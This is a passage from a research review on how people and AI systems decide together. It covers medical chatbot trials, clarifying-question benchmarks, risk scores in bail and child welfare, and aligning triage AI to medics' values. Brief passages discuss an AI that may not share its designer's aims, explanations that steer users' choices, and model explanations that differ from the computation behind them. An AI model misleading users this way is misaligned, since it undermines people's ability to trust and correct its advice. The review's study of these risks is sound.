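When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care at most 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

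| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person, in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |

The first drop suggests that people weren't giving the models the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One person seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it.

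The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second drop is between the conditions the models mentioned and the ones people listed. The advice was mixed, so this drop doesn't simply show people ignoring good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, which counted an answer as right if any condition in it was relevant. This made a shorter list less likely to be right.

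A model's accuracy when working alone was a poor guide to how much relevant information it gave users. Llama 3 was the most accurate when given the full scenario, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. People who used Command R+ nevertheless named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are within the margin of error. Scores on medical exam questions were no better a guide. In several scenarios, a model correctly answered more than 80% of the questions on the same conditions, but fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

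Participants were reading about symptoms they didn't have. Someone in pain may describe it more fully, or may be too frightened to. The trial took place in 2024, so it can't show how people would fare with current models, which may ask better questions. Researchers have directly tested whether these models do.

### When a question is worth its cost

Doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. An AI system that interviews users has to choose its questions, since each one takes the user's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the measure of information value to this choice. The net value of a question is the information value of its answer, given the system's current probabilities, minus the burden of asking it. The system asks the question with the highest net value, updates its probabilities and repeats. It stops asking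 and acts when no question has a positive net value.

Someone with a headache wants to know whether to rest or go to hospital. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cause is dangerous. Resting loses 100 points if it is, and going to hospital loses 20 points if it isn't. Without more information, resting loses 10 points on average and going to hospital loses 18, so the system should recommend rest.

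The AI could first ask whether the headache came on suddenly. Suppose 20% of such people would say yes, and 45% of those have a dangerous cause, compared with 1.25% of the rest. If the user says yes, the best advice is to go to hospital, with an average loss of 11 points. If the user says no, the best advice is to rest, with an average loss of 1.25 points. The overall average loss is 3.2 points, so asking reduces it by 6.8 points. The question is worth asking unless the burden on the user outweighs that reduction.

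The system could also ask the person's age. Suppose the answer would move the chance of a dangerous cause to either 8% or 12%. Going to hospital is the better choice only if that chance is above one in six (about 17%), so the advice would be the same either way. The answer would make the diagnosis more certain, but it wouldn't help with the decision. A system that chooses the question that most reduces its uncertainty can therefore waste the user's time.

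Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They compared it with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passed a set level. The rule did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although it needed no tuning and the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task.

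A language model has to supply every input to this calculation by listing the possibilities, estimating their probabilities and predicting how the user would answer. If a sudden bleed isn't on its list, the calculation will give no value to asking how the headache began.

### Inferring a goal from a conversation

The missing information may concern what the user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as a game in which an assistant shares the user's goal but doesn't know what it is. Anything the user says or does is then evidence about the goal. If $g$ is a possible goal and $m$ is the user's latest message, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

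$$P(g \mid m) \propto P(g)\,P(m \mid g)$$

Suppose a household assistant thinks a user is as likely to avoid dairy as not. She then asks for oat milk in her coffee, which 60% of people who avoid dairy would do, compared with 10% of people who don't. The probability that she avoids dairy rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The same method can track what she knows, with different states of knowledge as the possibilities and what she mentions or asks about as the evidence.

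*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary language to decide whether to ask the user a question or act. A model writes several guesses at the user's intent and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. It then drafts some questions and actions, simulates the user's response to each, and compares their expected net benefits.

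The system also accounts for users' ability to correct mistakes. If the assistant can show the user a recipe before it starts cooking, she can object to the butter, so asking about dairy first would only add a step. When simulated users could correct answers, the system asked fewer questions, and with one small model it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Asking first is more useful when the action is hard to undo.

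On a set of simulated cooking tasks, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Some of the system's advantage came from examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied about half, roughly the same as a method that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

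Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their system is short-sighted, because it values each question as if it would act straight after the answer. In the hidden-profile example, if each answer gives the doctor one more point for B, the first only brings her to a tie. A short-sighted system would therefore assign no value to the first question and never ask the second, whose answer would change the decision.

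### Discussing the reasons instead of the recommendation

A person and an AI can also ask each other about the reasons for their views. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma and Zheng, 2024) describes a system in which the person and the AI each give an opinion on every dimension of a case, discuss the dimensions on which they differ, and can then revise their opinions. A language model conducts the conversation and connects it to a separate model built for the task. In an exploratory test on graduate admissions, people made better decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately with this system than with conventional explanations.

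Comparing views at this level can help even when the partners agree overall. In the hidden-profile example, both recommend A, so a system that starts a discussion only when recommendations differ wouldn't start one. If each partner had to list the points in favor of each treatment, they would see that they have different reasons for B. Discussing each dimension can also show whether a disagreement is about facts or values, which recommendations alone can't show. If an admissions officer accepts the AI's estimate of an applicant's research experience but gives research less weight than the AI does, more evidence about the applicant won't resolve their disagreement.

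### Whether current models ask when they should

The most direct recent test is a benchmark that Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) present in *From Questions to Decisions* and describe as ongoing work. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The model gets a request and incomplete records, while an operator has the missing facts. In one task, the model plans rides for two vehicles, and the operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40.

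The researchers used optimisation software to calculate how much each missing fact matters. For a fact $h$, they found the plan $x$ whose worse result, with or without the fact, is as good as possible:

$$\text{regret}(h) = \min_x \max\{\text{loss of } x \text{ if } h \text{ is false},\ \text{loss of } x \text{ if } h \text{ is true}\}$$

A regret of zero means that the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, so there is no reason to ask. Unlike the expected value of a question, regret doesn't require an estimate of how likely the fact is. It still depends on what else the planner knows. In the same task, a 25-minute limit on rides makes no difference by itself but changes the best plan once the planner knows the other facts.

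Many of the facts that change the plan are paired with one that sounds just as important but doesn't change it. For example, Vehicle 2 also has an earlier deadline, but the best plan already meets it. A model that asks about everything will learn both kinds of fact equally often, but one that works out what its plan depends on should learn the facts that change the plan more often than those that don't.

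| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter, learned before the first plan | Look-alike facts learned | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 58% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. Most of the failures in the table therefore come from missing information, although some models also struggled with the planning itself on the larger tasks. The models learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the look-alikes, and on 17 of the larger tasks this difference disappeared. On those 17, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the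 look-alikes.

The final plans are better because a model could revise its plan twice after the operator rejected it. GLM-5.3 Flash improved a good deal even though it asked almost no questions. Having a draft rejected may be an easy way to find out what is wrong with a delivery route, but a model shouldn't learn about a patient's drug allergy this way.

The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so a model that asks whether there are any other constraints learns nothing. This rule stops models from collecting every fact at once, but it probably makes the test harder than real life, where a dispatcher would likely answer such a question.

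Models were also poor at asking questions in other tests from 2026, though these tests used older models. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Annie, whom different actresses played in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When the researchers asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said it was, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the researchers just asked the question itself, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

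These figures may overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition was a general tendency to give that label. In the other setting, the models were told to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make models much better at asking for missing information. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test with ambiguous programming requests, found that models with extended reasoning wrote better code when the requirements were complete but were not much better at asking about missing ones. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, it asked fewer questions. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether it needed more information.

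Making every model ask more questions would not be enough either. In *LHAW* (2026), which removed details from long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. Gemini models most often had the opposite fault and left things unclear in 31%. Another language model made these judgements, so the percentages are approximate.

### What simulated users cannot show

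In most of these tests, a language model plays the user, because testing every system on people would be slow and expensive. The medical trial shows how misleading this can be. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with at most 34.5% for real people. The simulated patients were also much more uniform, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

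Tang and colleagues found a similar difference in how people answer. They had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. When a plan was wrong, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. The researchers then built a simulated operator that copied how people replied, including how often they left out the fact (48%), and used it to compare the four models.

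Even that version can't reproduce every way people fail to pass on information. The 19 participants had the missing facts in written notes and could get hints about which note a question concerned, so they didn't have to remember a fact or realise that it was relevant. A patient who has had a headache since yesterday has no such notes, and may not think how it started is worth mentioning.

Experiments with simulated users also can't measure how much of a burden a question is to a real user. Both systems that weigh a question's value against its burden use a figure the researchers chose for the burden. A model playing a patient user will keep answering, but real users may answer the first three questions carefully and the fourth carelessly, or stop using the system.

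## Whose costs and goals the advice serves

A doctor and an AI that have shared everything they know about a patient may still favour different actions, because they weigh the possible errors differently. Let $C_1$ be the cost of acting wrongly, such as treating a healthy patient, and $C_2$ the cost of wrongly not acting, such as leaving a sick one untreated. By the same reasoning as in the umbrella example, treating is the better choice when the probability of disease, $p$, satisfies

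$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

If a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, treatment is the better choice when the chance of disease is above 10%. Suppose an AI recommends treatment only above 50%, the threshold that produces the most right answers. It will advise against treating a patient whose chance of disease is 30%. Counting a false alarm as 1, following that advice has an expected loss of 2.7 (0.3 × 9), while treating the patient has an expected loss of 0.7 (0.7 × 1). The AI's probability is correct, and its advice would suit a doctor who thought both errors equally bad.

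The AI's advice conflicts with this doctor's costs only for patients between 10% and 50%. The difference in thresholds matters most for diseases where the evidence leaves many patients in that range, and hardly matters if the AI can put nearly every patient close to 0% or 100%. Within the range, following the advice adds 0.2 to the doctor's costs for a patient at 12% and 3.5 for a patient at 45%.

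### Probabilities and poor proxies

An AI that reports a calibrated probability instead of a recommendation avoids this conflict, because it lets the doctor weigh the possible errors. A designer who wants the AI to give recommendations has to find out first how serious each doctor considers each kind of error, and update this if it changes from patient to patient.

This works only if the AI predicts the event that the doctor cares about. Prediction models learn from recorded outcomes, called labels, which are often proxies for the real ones. Suppose the doctor wants to know whether a patient has a disease, but the model predicts whether he will be diagnosed with it within a year. Suppose also that healthy patients are never diagnosed, and some sick patients aren't either.

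| | Patients with good access to care | Patients with poor access to care |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sick patients who get a diagnosis | 90% | 40% |
| Model's probability of a diagnosis | 6% | 6% |
| Actual chance of disease | 6.7% | 15% |
| Best choice with a 10% threshold | Don't treat | Treat |

The model is calibrated for diagnoses in both groups, but a doctor who compares its 6% with her threshold will leave the second group untreated. No single threshold would be right for both groups, so she would have to know how diagnoses relate to the disease in each.

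*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted what each patient would cost, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The paper estimates that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Choosing to predict cost instead of need was a value judgment, and it produced the disparity. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing how accurately it did so would not have revealed the problem.

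### Judges and risk scores

Pretrial release decisions show how hard it can be to say which outcome matters. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk for defendants the judges had released, then simulated what would happen if the model chose whom to detain.

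The model's choices would have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number of people detained by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

These figures would be misleading if judges were pursuing some other aim. A judge may detain a low-risk defendant because the defendant seems violent, or release a high-risk one because he would otherwise lose his job. If the score leaves out things that only the judge considers, the model looks better than the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They checked several other aims and found that the model could also reduce rearrests, including for violent crimes, and racial disparities in detention. This makes a hidden aim less likely to explain the whole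 gap, but they could check only aims that appear in the data, which don't show whether a defendant had a job to lose.

In a related setting, judges clearly had another aim. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac examined a score that Virginia introduced to help judges decide which people convicted of nonviolent crimes could avoid prison. Young people reoffend more often, so the score classed many of them as high risk. The judges often gave them lenient sentences anyway, in line with the traditional view that youth makes an offender less blameworthy. This leniency would be an error if the judges' only aim were to prevent reoffending, but not if they also cared about what an offender deserves.

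The best direct test of pretrial advice to judges is a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided about 1,900 cases and saw a risk assessment with a recommendation in a random subset of them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following them without the judge would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. The researchers could separately count how often bail was imposed on someone who would have behaved well and how often it was not imposed on someone who wouldn't, so readers can decide how much weight to give each error. However, the experiment mainly concerned one judge, and another might have used the same advice differently.

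### Screening reports of child abuse

Since 2016, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 before deciding whether to investigate. The score reflects the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. Removal is a proxy for danger that also depends on the county's own later decisions. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found the workers were concerned with the child's immediate safety, which the two-year prediction did not address.

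*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of these decisions. If the county had acted on the score alone, the gap between its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9%. The workers said they had considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

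A smaller gap alone doesn't show that the workers made better decisions, because that depends on which children were in danger. But judging the workers only by later removals would be unfair, since it would count every departure from the county's pattern of removals as a mistake.

A software fault provided a test that depends less on such judgements. For a time, the tool calculated some scores from faulty data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with the correct ones and reports that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, so they must have had other information about the risk. Some of their overrides therefore came from knowledge, and would have been justified even if they had shared the designers' aims exactly.

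### When an override is a mistake

If a doctor treats a patient who the AI estimates has a 6% chance of disease, she may know something that raises the probability, she may think a missed disease is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, or she may be making a mistake. A single decision can't distinguish these explanations, but Rambachan (2024) shows in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that a pattern of decisions sometimes can.

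His test identifies choices that no set of costs could justify. Suppose a judge releases defendants below some level of risk and detains those above it. Among defendants with a previous failure to appear, 50% of those she releases fail to appear. Among defendants without one, at most 40% of those she detains would have failed to appear. Her threshold must then be at least 50%, since everyone she releases should be below it, and at most 40%, since everyone she detains should be above it. No single threshold fits both groups, even if she has private information about each defendant, so she is misjudging how a previous failure to appear relates to risk.

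Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released, but the test requires only an upper limit. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges help to set that limit. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes of this kind.

To apply the test, someone must still specify which features of a defendant may affect the costs. If the judge is allowed to consider jailing a first offender worse than jailing a repeat offender, the two groups can have different thresholds, and the contradiction in the example disappears. Rambachan allowed judges' costs to vary with features such as a defendant's race and age, to avoid blaming judges for errors they hadn't made. This doesn't make race a legitimate reason for detention, so an override can be consistent with a person's aims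 even when those aims are unacceptable.

Most overrides in another study seem to have been mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen the cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and appeared to use relevant private information more and overreact less to striking events. The study measured success by defendants' misconduct, so a judge who released people for other reasons would score badly. That could explain some of the poor results, but not why some judges beat the algorithm by the same measure.

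An organisation could learn more by asking people for a reason when they override the AI's advice. A hospital could use later outcomes to test a factual reason, such as "The patient told me he has had chest pains". Outcomes can't test a reason about the patient's values, such as "He would rather risk the disease than take the drug", but the hospital can ask him whether it is true.

### Designing advice around the response

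A recommendation can also change the consequences a decision-maker faces for a mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could say they had followed the algorithm if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

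The effect can also work against the person's own aims. Suppose the doctor with the 10% threshold has to justify herself whenever she departs from a recommendation, and that this is half as bad for her as a false alarm. If the AI recommends no treatment, her expected loss is now $(1-p) + 0.5$ if she treats the patient and still $9p$ if she doesn't. Her threshold rises from 10% to 15%. She will leave patients with a 12% chance of disease untreated, although her beliefs about them and her view of how bad a missed disease is haven't changed.

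McLaughlin and Spiess show in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) that people respond too strongly to recommendations when they have something to lose by departing from them, and that an algorithm can improve decisions by strategically withholding some recommendations. In the example, the hospital could show the doctor no recommendation for patients between 10% and 15%, so that she would have nothing to depart from.

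*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) classifies cases by how the human would respond to a recommendation. In some cases she would follow whatever the algorithm recommended, and in others she would make the same choice regardless. A designer who knows how she would respond in each case can give a recommendation where it would improve her decision and withhold it where she would decide better alone. Past decisions made without the algorithm don't show how people will respond to it, so the designer needs to try different recommendations in comparable cases.

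Designing advice around how a person will respond to it is harder to defend when the designer and the person have different aims. Suppose a hospital thinks a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so it wants every patient with more than a 10% chance of disease to be treated. The doctor thinks the two errors are equally bad, so she treats only patients above 50%. Among the patients above 10%, half have a 30% chance of disease and half have an 80% chance. If the AI shows her the exact probabilities, she will treat only the second half. If it tells her only that a patient is above 10%, the average chance is 55%, so she will treat them all. The coarser display serves the hospital's aims better because it withholds information that would change her decision.

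She could know exactly how the display works and still respond this way, so the hospital wouldn't have to deceive her. Whether the design is acceptable depends on why she weighs errors differently from the hospital. If she underweights missed cases because nobody complains to her about them, the hospital has reason to correct for it. If she is acting on her patients' wishes, the display defeats the purpose of having her decide.

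The AI itself may also have the wrong aims. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares her objectives and has to choose which facts about patients to give it. More facts make an aligned AI more useful and a misaligned one more harmful. In their solution, the designer discloses attributes that pick out small groups of patients with a high need for treatment and leaves the other patients indistinguishable. For example, a hospital might let the AI see a rare test result that nearly always calls for treatment, but withhold details that would let it sort ordinary patients by its own standard.

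### Triage and shared values

Experts in medical triage disagree about whom to treat first after a battle or a mass shooting, even when they agree on the facts. Much of the research on whether an AI should share its user's values comes from *In the Moment*, a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Its premise is that people may be more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI that decides as they would. The programme aims to develop a numerical alignment score, and *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes this score as a way to establish appropriate trust.

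Researchers have to measure values before they can measure similarity. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) measures them with forced choices, a long-standing method in moral psychology. Each scenario offers several decisions that correspond to high or low levels of an attribute, such as aversion to risk. Most scenarios test only one attribute, so that the choice is easy to interpret. A system set to a high or low level of that attribute should make the matching choice.

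*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) concerns triage decisions of this kind, and its title states the main finding. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, give detailed results from an experiment on the same question with 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. It covered four attributes:

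- how far someone gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened
- how far she favours members of her own military unit
- how far she protects her own safety
- how far she searches for more casualties instead of treating those she has found.

Each participant first made decisions that revealed her own position on these attributes. She then saw decisions by several AI systems and rated her trust in each. One system was set to match her closely, one was set to differ from her as much as possible, and one was a baseline with no target. The alignment score compared her earlier decisions with those she saw the AI make, so it did not depend on her own impression of how similar they were.

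Alignment scores correlated only weakly with trust, at 0.22 when the systems differed on one attribute and 0.23 when they differed on several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation was much clearer. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Each one-unit increase in the alignment score multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.75.

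The two results are compatible, because a slight preference is enough to settle a forced choice. People also use rating scales differently, which weakens any correlation with trust across participants. But a medic with a real casualty could refuse to delegate, and a choice between two systems doesn't measure how often medics would refuse. DARPA (2022) originally planned a stricter comparison, in which triage professionals who didn't know the source of each decision would choose among those made by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human.

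*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that used a simpler measure with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The study compared participants' trust when the AI made the same triage choice as they did with their trust when it made a different one. A match raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI, so they seem to have strengthened existing trust more than they created new trust.

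Matching choices are easy to see, but they can give a false impression of shared values. Suppose a medic treats the most badly injured person first, and an AI treats the most innocent person first. They will make the same choice whenever the most innocent person is also the most badly injured. After ten such cases, the medic may believe that the AI shares her priorities, although none of those cases could have revealed the difference. She would perceive high similarity between their values when a well-designed measure would show low similarity. She could also underestimate the similarity if an AI with her priorities misjudges an injury and makes a choice she wouldn't. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) therefore separates agreement with an AI adviser's decision from agreement with its reasoning.

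Measured similarity is also imperfect, because the score depends on which attributes researchers choose and how they write the scenarios. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) found in a triage task that small changes to the target preferences could greatly change how models ranked. Somewhat reassuringly, McVay and colleagues found that participants' scores on the written assessment predicted parts of their behaviour in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients.

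None of these experiments shows that delegating to a similar AI leads to better care. A shared view of who deserves priority doesn't make an AI better at recognising internal bleeding, and a medic who trusts it because of its values may stop checking its facts. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an AI that serves people's goals will sometimes have to reduce their trust in it. For example, it might warn a medic that it has little experience with blast injuries.

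### Values that people haven't settled

An AI can match a person's values only if the person has values to match. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. For similar reasons, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) questions whether the usual methods, which assume stable preferences, suit moral decisions. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, point out that people often struggle to state their goals.

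Language models tend not to express this uncertainty. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that models' priorities in kidney allocation differed sharply from people's. Unlike people, the models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose a coin toss.

An AI can often advise someone without knowing their exact values. If a doctor says a missed disease is between three and nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability of disease above which she should treat is somewhere between 10% and 25%. She should therefore treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease and not one with a 5% chance. At 15%, the decision depends on how much worse she considers a missed disease, so the AI should tell her that instead of choosing for her. It is also worth asking her more about what she wants in such cases, because her answer could settle the decision.

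### Values that conflict

The person deciding may not be the one whose values should count. According to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a good decision fits the values of the decision-maker or of the organisation she decides for. In medicine, the patient's values should count too. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of disease and thinks the treatment would be as bad as the disease left untreated. For him, treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 50%. An AI that matched the doctor's 10% threshold would recommend a treatment that he has good reason to refuse.

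In a triage example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. A baseline system treats the thief first. One set to consider moral desert treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". Some medics might do the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. A military system that closely matched a medic's preference for treating her own unit first could therefore help her break the law.

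*From Talk to Triage* argues that alignment should vary with the context and the user rather than follow one universal set of values. This suits choices on which the law and professional rules leave room, such as whether to keep searching for casualties. Where they leave none, a designer can treat the rule as a limit on the available actions and apply the medic's preferences only within it. Chen and Xie (2026) add, in *The Alignment Target Problem*, that people don't always judge humans and AI systems by the same standard. A medic may forgive a colleague who saves a friend first and still object to a machine built to do the same. If so, her own behaviour would be the wrong target even for an AI aligned to her.

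### Advice that changes the values it serves

An AI that adapts to someone's values may also alter them. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn that explanations matched to a user's decision criteria can steer her decisions, especially when they are inaccurate but plausible. For example, if a doctor cares most about avoiding side effects, the AI could always describe the hospital's preferred drug as the gentlest. She would then no longer be choosing by her stated values, even though they had not changed.

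Decisions made with an AI's advice can misrepresent how bad a person considers each kind of error. Suppose the doctor with the 10% threshold follows an AI that recommends treatment only above 50%, because she is busy and it is usually right. Her records will show that she treats only patients above 50%. A system that learns from those records will wrongly infer that she considers both errors equally bad. Its next version will recommend treatment above 50%, which her own choices will appear to support. To avoid this, designers would need to use decisions she made before seeing any advice, or ask her directly, and repeat the measurement later. If her threshold has moved, they should ask her why, since she may have learned something about the disease or may only have become used to the AI.

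## Should the AI reason like the human or differently?

An AI can share a doctor's goals but reach its answers in ways the doctor would not. The doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a fever and a crackle in the lungs, while the AI relies on the texture of one patch of the X-ray. Some researchers want AI systems to reason as their users do, so that people can check them. The opposing view is that an AI that reasons like its user will make the same mistakes, and so can't correct the user's.

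An AI can resemble a person in two ways. Cognitive alignment means the AI weighs the same considerations as the person, by the same kind of rule. Representational alignment concerns how each organises information before drawing any conclusion, and it is high when both treat the same pairs of cases as alike. Researchers can measure it by asking a person how similar various scans are, calculating how close the same scans are in the AI's internal representation, and checking whether the two sets of figures correlate. A doctor may find two scans similar because both show fluid on the lungs, while an AI may place them close together because the same machine took them.

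### The case for similar reasoning

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for cognitive alignment. In high-stakes decisions, they say, people want to know an AI's reasons so that they can predict where it will fail. They suggest that people follow reasoning more easily when it resembles their own, because they tend to understand others by comparison with themselves. If so, a doctor could more easily spot and correct a bad step in an AI that reasons as she does. They conclude that many people prefer to delegate such decisions to an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that researchers should know how to build one. They suggest that some people and organisations may trust only such an AI to act for them, but they don't claim that it is always best.

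The weak point in the case for humanlike reasoning is the assumption that people understand an AI better when its reasoning is familiar. Proponents acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. The indirect evidence is mostly about trust. In a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, for example, dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own, but that doesn't show they were better at noticing its mistakes.

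Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary AI systems of equal accuracy. One couldn't explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in ways that could feel foreign, while the other reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. Most participants (86.6%) could imagine situations in which they would prefer the one that reasoned like a person. A clear majority preferred it in 5 of 16 uses, including giving moral advice, deciding bail and choosing military targets. For tracing software faults and flagging card fraud, participants leaned towards the system with unfamiliar reasoning.

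The wording favoured the third system, since few people would choose "foreign" reasoning over that of someone thoughtful and informed. A later question about kidney allocation and self-driving cars was fairer, because it included a system whose unfamiliar reasoning was easy to understand and could be modified. Participants still preferred a system that reasoned like them, even if they couldn't modify it. But similarity wasn't their main concern. On a scale from 0 to 5, a clear explanation mattered 0.80 points more to their trust in high-stakes uses than in low-stakes ones, while having the system decide as they would mattered only 0.37 points more.

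An AI that reasons like the human is hard to build, partly because designers usually learn from people's choices, which different rules can explain equally well. Many models of moral choices add up weighted features, but Keswani and colleagues report that many people they interviewed described rules with thresholds. A doctor who never gives a kidney to a patient with less than a year to live reasons differently from a model that lets having a young family make up for a poor prognosis, yet the two may agree on nearly every patient. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't reliably show how it reasons, because its stated reasoning often differs from the computation that produced its answer.

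The AI may not have to match the human exactly. In interviews by Borders and colleagues, military medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who would take more or less personal risk than they would, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in triage were often unwilling to delegate to someone who put their own group first.

### The case for different reasoning

The argument for having the AI reason differently from the human is based on the value of information. If an AI has the same facts as a doctor and reasons about them in the same way, it will reach the same answer, right or wrong, and so add nothing to the decision.

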